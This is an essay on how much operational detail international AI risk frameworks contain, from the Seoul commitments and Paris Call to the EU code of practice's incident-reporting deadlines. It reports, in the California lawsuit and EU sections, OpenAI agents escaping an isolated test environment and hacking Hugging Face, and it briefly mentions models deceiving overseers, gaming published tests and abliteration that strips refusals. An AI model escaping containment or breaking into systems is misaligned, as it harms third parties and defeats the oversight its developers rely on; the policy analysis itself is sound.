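# How much operational detail international AI risk frameworks need, and how other safety regimes added it

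## What makes a safety requirement operational

In international frameworks on AI risk, governments, often with companies, set out how developers should handle the dangers of advanced AI. These frameworks may be summit declarations, voluntary commitments, treaties or codes of practice. Most concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The frameworks largely share the aims that developers should build safe models, let independent experts evaluate them, and give timely warning of danger.

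Few of these texts specify what a developer must measure, which result is too dangerous to accept, when a report is due or who checks it. These specifics are the operational detail of a requirement. With them, a developer knows what to do and an outsider can tell whether the developer did it. Older international regimes for nuclear power, aviation, shipping, chemical and biological weapons, and banking have all had to decide how much of this detail to write down, and they have made different choices.

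### Principles and rules

A principle states an aim and leaves the means to those who must meet it, while a rule prescribes or forbids a specific act in advance. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a traffic law that could either tell drivers to "drive at a reasonable speed" or forbid them to exceed 70 miles per hour on a motorway. Under the speed limit, lawmakers decide beforehand what is safe enough, drivers can check their speed on the speedometer, and the police need only a camera. Under the principle, the driver decides what is reasonable for the road and weather, and an official or a court decides afterwards whether the driver judged well.

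Both kinds are common outside AI. The US manual on laboratory biosafety assigns laboratories to levels according to the germs they handle, and prescribes containment measures for each level, including the position of handwashing sinks. Under British financial law, firms are expected to show that fair treatment of customers is central to their business, but they work out for themselves how to achieve it.

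Safety requirements range from general to specific, and most fall somewhere in between. The principle that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure is at the general end. A more specific requirement obliges developers to evaluate each system for dangerous capabilities before they release it. A still more specific one obliges them to use a named protocol for that evaluation, and sets a limit on the result and a consequence for exceeding it. For example, a hypothetical rule might require the developer to run a fixed set of hacking tasks under fixed conditions and, if the model completes more than a stated share of them, to hold it back until an outside assessor has approved the safeguards.

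A requirement can be a rule without being operational in any useful sense. Schuett and colleagues class the duty to evaluate before release as a rule, but a developer could run a weak test for an afternoon, discover a serious capability, release the model the next day and still comply.

Schuett and colleagues stress that the right degree of specificity depends on the individual requirement, not the regime as a whole. One law can sensibly combine an exact rule on reporting accidents with a loose principle on security. The detail also need not all be in the same document. Statutes are usually more abstract than the regulations agencies issue under them, and regulations are usually more abstract than the technical standards engineers write, so a short, general law may be supplemented by a very detailed standard.

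### What each end of the scale costs

Rules give certainty and are easy to check. A driver doing 68 mph on a motorway knows she is within the limit, and a camera can confirm it. Judging whether a speed is "reasonable" takes an official with time, knowledge and discretion, and discretion can produce arbitrary or biased decisions. Schuett and colleagues, who want frontier AI regulation to begin mostly with principles, note, however, that a company may spend heavily on working out whether it meets a long list of technical rules, while some principles are easy to satisfy.

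Whoever writes a rule has to know in advance what it should require. In frontier AI, developers are the most likely to know which tests and safeguards work. A regulator who guesses may burden harmless conduct, miss harmful conduct, or both. A test written for today's models may also reveal little about next year's, so rules for a fast-moving technology need frequent revision, while a general standard such as "safe and secure" can stay in place for decades.

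Rules can also lead some firms to tick boxes and stop thinking about the risk. Others game the rules. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test and made the cars run cleaner during it than on the road. An AI developer could in theory game a published test by training a model on its tasks. Principles are harder to game, and they let companies invent better safeguards than lawmakers had thought of. But a cautious company may do more than a principle requires and a reckless one much less, and when harm follows, the company that interpreted the principle and the lawmaker who left it open share responsibility.

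This comparison rests on general scholarship about regulation, particularly Decker's 2018 study for the British business ministry. It contrasts pure types and does not measure how AI companies behave under either. A more precise rule is also not necessarily stricter. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed. The vague instruction would slow them to 40, while a limit of 55 would not slow them at all.

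### Eight questions

What a requirement needs, then, is the right detail, which may be less than the maximum. Eight questions bring out whether it is there.

| Question | What the lack of an answer prevents |
|---|---|
| Whom does the requirement bind, and from what moment? | A developer cannot tell whether a particular model or release is covered, and a regulator cannot prove that it is. |
| What must they do? | A developer cannot plan the work. A regulator cannot reject a token effort. |
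| How do testers measure the result? | Two testers cannot obtain comparable results, so neither can correct the other. |
| What is the limit? | A developer has a score but does not know when to stop. A regulator cannot call any score a breach. |
| By what deadline? | A regulator cannot call a report late. |
| What evidence goes to whom? | A developer does not know which records to keep, and a regulator cannot reconstruct what the developer found. |
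| Who checks, and what follows a failure? | A regulator has no mandate to act, and a careful developer has no assurance that its rivals bear the same cost. |
| How does the text change? | A regulator cannot retire an obsolete test. A developer cannot tell which version applies. |

Recent disputes over AI models show most of these gaps in practice. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and their risk assessments. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about safety tests. Nine days later, its head of product for Gemini told a journalist that there was no model card, the document describing how a model was built and tested, because Google considered the release "experimental".

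Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, written for *Fortune*, that Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June. Sixty British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay a failure to honour the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. Both positions were defensible because the commitments set no deadline for a report and did not define when a model counts as released. The lawmakers also thought the card included too little about external testing, but the commitments did not specify what a report must contain, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

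In effect, the letter asked Google to fill these gaps itself by counting a model as deployed once the public can use it, publishing its safety evaluations on a set timetable, and naming the outside testers. It can be just as unclear which models such a pledge covers. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since other OpenAI systems beat it on many benchmarks.

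More detailed texts also run into trouble, usually with later items on the list. SB 53, a Californian law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework at the time prescribed extra safeguards for models with "high" cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving their overseers or sabotaging safety research. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had placed in that class. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, saw no sign of the extra safeguards and alleged a breach. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only where high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It called its framework's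 wording "ambiguous".

OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, backed by its own experts' judgement. This gap is more serious than the uncertainty over whether autonomy belongs in the condition, which better drafting could settle. Determining whether GPT-5.3-Codex met the condition requires a measurement protocol, a written procedure that fixes how testers measure a quantity so that different testers get comparable results. Without one, outsiders cannot check the company's conclusion and can only accept or reject it.

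The same release shows that a threshold, the stated level at which a duty begins or an activity must stop, needs a rule for inconclusive results. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity but treated it as High anyway. Another developer with the same evidence might have waited for proof and could still have claimed to respect the threshold.

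OpenAI also used that safety report to clarify the disputed clause. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. In his view, the company had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. A fixed amendment procedure, with a date on each version, would at least have shown which text applied on the day of the release.

A company can publish plenty of evidence without showing that it has met a requirement. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to meet the Californian law. Under it, the company assesses every new model in four categories (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control) and assigns a risk tier from one to three in each, with matching safeguards. In mid-September, Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety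 law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in any of its major releases since, including its flagship GPT-6 Astra. The company had instead published evaluations under an older internal framework, so readers had results on a different scale from the one it had committed to use. According to the Midas Project, the older framework also contains no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

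### Binding force, precision and delegation

Making a requirement binding does not make clear what it demands. The Google dispute arose under the voluntary Seoul pledge, and the OpenAI disputes took much the same course under a binding law with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Abbott and colleagues, a group of political scientists and international lawyers, distinguish three properties that people often confuse. Obligation is how far a text legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously the text defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties give third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the text, resolve disputes and possibly make further rules. The three properties can vary independently.

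The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is a binding treaty, but most of its substantive commitments are general, and some are little more than exhortation. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a recent text of the same broad type. Agenda 21, the programme that states adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, sets out detailed norms on numerous issues, but its drafters clearly did not intend it to bind anyone. Abbott and colleagues rank commitments as least precise when they are so loose that nobody can determine whether conduct complies with them. Negotiators mostly choose vagueness deliberately, because domestic or international politics rule out anything firmer, and it seldom results from clumsy drafting.

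Delegation can supply the missing detail later. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to interpret the phrase. Their decisions have built up an increasingly precise body of precedent, from which firms today can learn much more about what the act forbids than they can from its text. The founders of the European Economic Community combined specific rules with delegation. They prohibited price-fixing agreements by name because they could foresee them. For agreements they could not foresee, they authorised the European Court to apply a general ban on those that distort competition.

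A California lawsuit is now putting AI developers through the same process. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The state sued in November under very general standards, alleging that OpenAI created a "public nuisance" and engaged in "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The attorney general wants a judge to order changes in the company's conduct and make it surrender profits from those practices (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If the case reaches judgment, the court may have to decide how secure a test environment for such models needs to be. Other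 developers would then have a more definite standard to follow, but OpenAI would learn it only after the incident being judged.

International bodies can seldom clarify vague rules, because few have courts or agencies with powers comparable to domestic ones. Abbott and colleagues observe that, in practice, vague international norms are mostly interpreted by the actors they are meant to govern. No central legislature can overturn a self-serving reading. Precision therefore matters more in international rules than in domestic law, where a judge can clarify a vague statute.

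States sometimes insist on precision to keep a third party from getting too much discretion. When governments negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998, the United States pressed for clear and specific definitions of every crime because it did not want to give the judges broad authority.

SB 53 combines the three properties in an unusual way: it is binding and the state can enforce it, but each company writes its own detailed rules. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini. A developer that writes demanding, precise rules therefore takes on more legal risk than one that writes modest, vague ones, which discourages detail.

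The mix can also change over time. Two years after the Vienna Convention, states added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise and binding rules on substances that deplete the ozone layer but delegated little authority. A system for reviewing how states carry out those rules, including a procedure for non-compliance, developed later. It has less authority than a court, but Abbott and colleagues judge that it has had some effect on what states do.

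## AI declarations from Seoul in 2024 to Paris in 2026

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to identify shared thresholds for when the risk from a frontier model becomes severe, and to make their national systems for managing AI risk compatible, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The signatories included the United States, Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, but not China.

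The ministers were concerned that a model might evade human oversight, act without people's explicit permission, or help non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons. They also listed factors that an assessment might consider, such as a model's capabilities, safeguards and foreseeable misuse. They did not settle how much help with a weapon would be too much, or which test would detect it, and Computer Weekly noted that the statement "lacked specificity".

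Michelle Donelan, then the British digital secretary, said companies would establish thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, and countries would collaborate "to set thresholds where risks become severe". The plan included a date only for the companies' thresholds.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments the day before. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, has the full text (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

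The companies accepted a deadline, a required document and a condition for stopping. The drafters added that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But each company could choose whether to base its threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or something else. If one company's limit is a test score and another's is a judgement about the likelihood of harm, nobody can say which is stricter.

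Thresholds shared by governments could have provided a common measure. The commitments allowed for them by stating that company thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party", but that clause has nothing to refer to until governments reach such an agreement.

Outside checking was optional, since companies promised only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks. They could withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit justified. They could also change their approach as the science developed, provided they published their reasons.

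The first results, which came before the companies developed their frameworks, disappointed some readers. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports that Lisa Soder of the policy organisation Interface complained about phrases such as "we may decide" to share information with governments. In the same article, Sara Hooker, a vice president at the AI developer Cohere, says that her company's response focused on privacy, security, data and the effects of its models across languages, while others concentrated on "more sci fi, long-term risks". Both kinds of response fitted the Seoul text, and Hooker wished luck to the policymakers who would have to reconcile them.

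### A common questionnaire

The Group of Seven, a club of large advanced economies, tried to make such reports easier to compare. It had already written the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that compiles data and advises on policy, opened an online platform where developers report on how they apply the code.

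Developers answer a guided series of questions about risk and transparency. Hersey describes a broad set of reporting tasks, including the effects of advanced models on copyright, data and privacy. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic agreed before the launch to upload their answers by 15 April 2025. The platform publishes the answers, so readers can compare them across companies.

Standard questions help with the problem Hooker described. If every company has to address the same topics, readers can see which company has left one out. Test results are harder to compare. Two developers may both report that they test whether their models can help with biological weapons, yet use different tasks, give the model different tools and stop after different amounts of effort. Readers couldn't tell from those answers which model is more dangerous. The questionnaire would need a measurement protocol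 to make the results comparable and a threshold to show which results call for action.

Peter Sarlin, who co-founded the Finnish AI company Silo AI, told the same conference that voluntary commitments might "bridge the gap between practical implementation and legislation". He also thought they further complicated matters for the people who had to comply.

### The Paris Call

In September 2025, more than 200 former heads of state, diplomats, Nobel laureates and AI specialists called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) helped launch the appeal. Its head, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, argued that nations that could not agree on what they wanted from AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do" (quoted in holo.mg, *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025).

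As of December 2026, the governments that met in Seoul had not agreed on the common threshold they had promised to find. The closest text to a successor is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced on 9 November after a meeting with leaders, executives and researchers. It cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork, but it neither sets a threshold nor repeats the promise to find one.

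Counts of the signatories differ. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies that evening. Her list omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds the developer Sakana AI.

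Al Bayan's Arabic report, *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, also lists six governments and says the leaders of the other three attended the meeting. It adds that the text was still open to others, so some governments may have joined later. Alternatively, the Dutch list may include everyone who attended.

Even on the Dutch count, the Call has narrower support than the Seoul texts. Only five of the 27 governments and five of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul appear on it. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but Stanciuc reports that the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

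The Call also answers fewer of the eight questions than the companies' commitments of 2024.

| Question | Companies' commitments, Seoul 2024 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound, and when? | Sixteen companies, for models that "match or exceed" the most advanced | Governments and companies that sign; no definition of a frontier model |
| What must they do? | Publish a framework, set thresholds, stop if risk stays too high | Disclose capabilities and known risks, support outside tests, build shutdown mechanisms |
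| How do testers measure? | Each company decides | By a common framework that signatories have yet to write |
| What is the limit? | Each company sets its own | None |
| By what deadline? | The February 2025 summit, for the framework only | None |
| What evidence goes to whom? | Public reports, with exceptions; more detail to home governments "as appropriate" | "Non-sensitive" test findings to a public repository |
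| Who checks, and what follows a failure? | No named checker; no sanction | Unnamed national authorities and outside evaluators; no sanction |
| How does the text change? | Companies may change their approach if they publish reasons | No procedure |

### What the Call's wording commits anyone to

The first of the Call's three main commitments is to establish "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". The Call names no author or deadline for the framework, which would focus on loss of control and on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories add that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an existing network of public institutes, "can play" a part in making test results comparable. Two and a half years earlier, ministers in Seoul had asked the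 AI safety institutes to do much the same job by sharing test data and agreeing on compatible guidelines, but the common method is still only planned.

The wording on publication is firmer. The signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a shared public repository, which "could" hold testing protocols, risk assessments and stress test results. They do not specify the format, who will run the repository, or who decides what is sensitive, and this last omission leaves each signatory to judge its own material. A company could publish the tests its model passed and withhold those it failed, and no reviewer would be responsible for objecting.

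The second commitment, on responsibility, contains the toughest phrase in the text. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", with independent third-party evaluation. In a country with detailed rules on frontier models, this adds political weight to existing duties, but where the authorities have not established or recognized any standards, there is nothing to comply with. The clause also does not settle which country's standards apply to a company that trains a model in one country and sells it in many others.

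Frontier developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks", but the Call does not specify when. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore cause the same dispute under this text as it did under the Seoul commitments. Developers also agree to support qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds a second qualifier, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

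Each qualifier has a reasonable purpose. A small update to a harmless model may not justify weeks of outside testing, and a developer may have security reasons for limiting access. But together the qualifiers let the developer decide whether testing is appropriate, how much is proportionate, and whether its current practice already suffices. A company could reasonably claim to comply whether it gives outsiders three days with a finished model or three months and access to its internal records.

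The most concrete promise is that developers will "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". It applies during training and internal use as well as after release. A rule that covered only released products would not have applied to the models that escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026.

An outsider could check whether a developer has built such a mechanism. But the Call's examples include "restrictions" and "pauses", so a company might satisfy it with a control that slows a model without stopping it. The Call sets no maximum time for a shutdown and requires no drill to show that the mechanism works. Most importantly, it does not specify when companies must use the mechanism they promised in Paris. In Seoul, companies had agreed to stop when risk stayed above their own thresholds, but they had not promised any particular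 means of stopping.

The words "within their control" add a further limit. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download the weights and run the model on other machines, and the developer cannot shut those copies down. Users can also alter the weights to remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, a technique known as abliteration. On this point, developers only "acknowledge the risk" and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models. They go slightly further on internal governance, where they recognise the importance of real-time monitoring and protected reporting lines for researchers, and are "committed to working on" a clear structure with independent oversight.

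The third commitment covers information sharing and early warning. The signatories "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". They have not yet agreed that they need a mechanism, let alone how many hours a company has to report. The incident clause would need more detail before anyone could apply it, because a developer that waits a month can still call its report timely.

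The wording on whistleblowers is stronger. Policymakers commit to offering secure and confidential channels for employees and others who report systemic risks on reasonable grounds. This at least makes clear who has to act, and an observer could later check whether a given government had opened such a channel.

### A first step, for the second time

CeSIA, the group behind the red-lines appeal, said that the Call lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc's report points to the absence of shared risk limits. In a French-language newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA had already proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which develops nuclear safety standards and sends out inspection missions. The new body would set common red lines for AI and verify that developers respect them. CeSIA concedes that data centres differ from nuclear plants and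 thinks that only some of the methods of control would transfer. But it expects companies to abandon, bypass or ignore principles that remain voluntary.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News, "I have nothing against anything in the statement," but he thinks it will fail without regulators to follow it up. CeSIA wants limits that the Call does not contain and someone to enforce them, while Martin-Bariteau mainly wants people with the authority to make sure signatories do what they have already promised.

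There are reasonable arguments for signing such a text anyway. Governments disagree about how to supervise AI, and a binding treaty would have to resolve that disagreement first. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. A voluntary declaration can also include companies whose government doesn't sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed, although the United States did not.

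The text can still be expanded. It remains open to new supporters, and the British government plans to advance international AI standards when it chairs the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. Global News suggests that a repository with a standard format could clarify the cryptic warnings that companies issue about their own models. The format is a plausible place to start because signatories could agree on it without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. The ozone treaties are also somewhat encouraging, since states added precise limits to a very general convention within three years.

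The Seoul texts were already a first step, though supporters describe the Call signed in Paris as a beginning. More than two years after Seoul, the Paris signatories promised to begin work on common evaluation but did not renew the promise of common thresholds. Libnanews notes that the Élysée's announcement includes no timetable or system of sanctions. Without a date for the next step, supporters and the critics who call the text empty have no agreed time to judge who was right.

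### A binding treaty with general duties

The Seoul and Paris texts are voluntary, but that is not their only weakness, so a treaty alone would not fix them. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on artificial intelligence for signature and described it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field.

The convention requires states to ensure that activities involving AI respect seven principles, including human dignity, equality, privacy, accountability and reliability. States must provide for repeated assessments of the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and for measures to prevent or reduce them. People must be able to challenge important decisions made with AI, and must be told when they are dealing with a machine. National authorities must also be able to ban or suspend particular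 uses. The organisation calls these limits "red lines", and each state decides where to draw them.

The drafters kept the convention technology-neutral so that it would last. As a result, it has no test for dangerous capabilities and no limit on them. It also exempts some areas where frontier risks arise. It does not apply to national defence, or to research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in-house may therefore fall outside the treaty, whereas the voluntary Paris Call expressly covers training and internal use.

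Each party also chooses whether to apply the convention's provisions to private companies directly or take other measures to the same end. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway will apply the principles and obligations directly, Ukraine will take other measures, and the European Union will meet its obligations through its own AI Act. The operational detail for companies in the Union will therefore come from European law.

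The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed it, but only the Union had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). It needs four more ratifications, and at least three must still come from member states because the Union is not one.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments show that they support regulation based on human rights. Signatories must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, even before they ratify it, under the general law of treaties.

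Some of the delay is ordinary, because ratification can require a parliamentary vote, legal review and new domestic rules. Portfolio gives a more political reason. Governments that like the convention's loose wording may be wary of the Conference of the Parties, the committee of state representatives that would begin work once the convention took effect. The committee could not judge cases or impose penalties, but it would monitor how states carry out the convention and might gradually develop shared expectations of what its general words require.

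### The case for a light touch

Some governments think new international requirements are the wrong goal. On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, endorsed non-binding principles that the United States had proposed. Business Standard reports that the endorsement was unanimous and included China and Russia.

The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) refers to "emerging technologies" throughout and does not mention AI by name. Ministers aim to apply each sector's existing rules first and to limit new regulation to matters those rules "cannot adequately address". A medical AI tool, for example, would stay under the regulator that already understands medical devices. Ministers also want governments to "consider the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". If a regulator delays a useful product for a year of extra tests, the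 people it would have helped go without it that year, a loss that safety rules seldom take into account.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) that governments could apply the principles to any new development and "within any legal system". Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argued at the same event that the technology was still at an early stage. He wanted governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than theoretical harm, and companies to be responsible for making their products safe.

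His advice is easier to apply to a biased hiring tool than to a frontier model, whose first serious harm may be very large. It also permits more regulation than it seems to, because AI models had already broken into another company's systems by September 2026. After the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technology sovereignty, cited the recent attacks by rogue models and said governments needed to prepare for such risks together.

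The principles may also be less restrictive than the US had wanted. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the day before that American officials would press other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Business Standard says the agreed document calls on members to avoid such bodies, but the published text contains no such clause. The text allows new rules that fill real gaps, and a government could argue that loss of control over a frontier model is such a gap, because no existing sector regulator is responsible for preventing it.

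The ministers also favour "performance-based and outcome-oriented standards", which let companies meet a regulatory goal by different technical routes. Such standards need measurement as much as detailed rules do, because the regulator has to know whether the company achieved the result. They could free developers from prescribed safeguards, but someone would still have to write down what counts as safe enough.

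G20 leaders had not adopted the principles by early December. Ministers had sent them to the leaders' summit, scheduled for 14 and 15 December according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, a preview published on 1 December, lists the summit's three main themes as deregulation, energy, and AI and emerging technologies.

### The US-China incident channel

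The United States and China both stayed out of the Paris Call, but in September 2026 they agreed on a narrower arrangement, to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel is meant to keep an accident or misunderstanding from turning into a national security crisis. For instance, if an AI agent of unknown origin attacked a power grid, a quick message might persuade the other government that the attack was not deliberate.

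A channel like this does not require agreement on acceptable risk, which may be why two rivals could consider it. It still needs basic operational detail, because officials must know which incidents to report, how soon, to which office and with what information. Terminology could make it harder to settle which incidents to report. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Read literally, that term might exclude a serious incident caused by an ordinary model.

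In mid-November, VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the notification mechanism was not yet operational. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed it in September, but communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two sides would use talks around that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems, and to share ways of testing advanced systems.

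President Trump and President Xi met there on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, told the newspaper that working teams now had to put the leaders' earlier understandings into practice.

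EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit the United States opposed global regulation of AI. That position is compatible with a bilateral warning channel, but it would be much harder to reconcile with the kind of shared thresholds the United States promised in Seoul to help identify. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

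## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union has already told companies which AI incidents to report and how, while the United States and China are still working out their incident channel. The EU's AI Act of 2024 states the duty to report serious incidents in one sentence, and a separate code of practice specifies what a report should contain, who receives it and how many days companies have to submit it.

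The Act's strictest duties for model developers concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly frontier models that could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A developer could dispute at length whether its model fits that description, so the Act presumes that a model does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary computer calculations).

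A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, and must notify the Commission when its model meets the condition. But the figure measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The developer may therefore argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may add models below the threshold.

Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. The code's Safety and Security chapter details these duties over more than 35 pages. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the official page for the code, the chapter matters only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

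### From "undue delay" to a deadline in days

Article 55 requires developers to track serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance.

Commitment 9 of the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* largely repeats the Act's wording on the duty to report incidents, and adds that companies must give the work enough resources. The measures, which are numbered instructions under each commitment, provide the detail. Developers must look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and make it easier for users and other companies to report them. They must record nine kinds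 of information, seven of which go into the first report: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The other two, a root cause analysis and any related patterns, including near misses, can follow.

The deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Days to report |
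|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a hack. The chapter gives no reason for the difference, but a possible reason is that an attack may still be spreading when the company discovers it, and a quick warning could protect other targets.

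The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in a serious incident, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the developer must report what is known and record what is missing. Only "exceptional circumstances" excuse a late first report. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. It must keep its records for at least five years.

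OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face dates it to 11–13 July 2026 and says the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A five-day deadline counted from that discovery would fall on 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended. A company with poor monitoring would discover its model's role later and so get a later deadline for the same harm.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

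Article 55 requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but doesn't specify how much risk may remain. Commitment 4 of the code makes each company write its own criteria for acceptable risk and apply them when it decides whether to continue developing, releasing or using a model.

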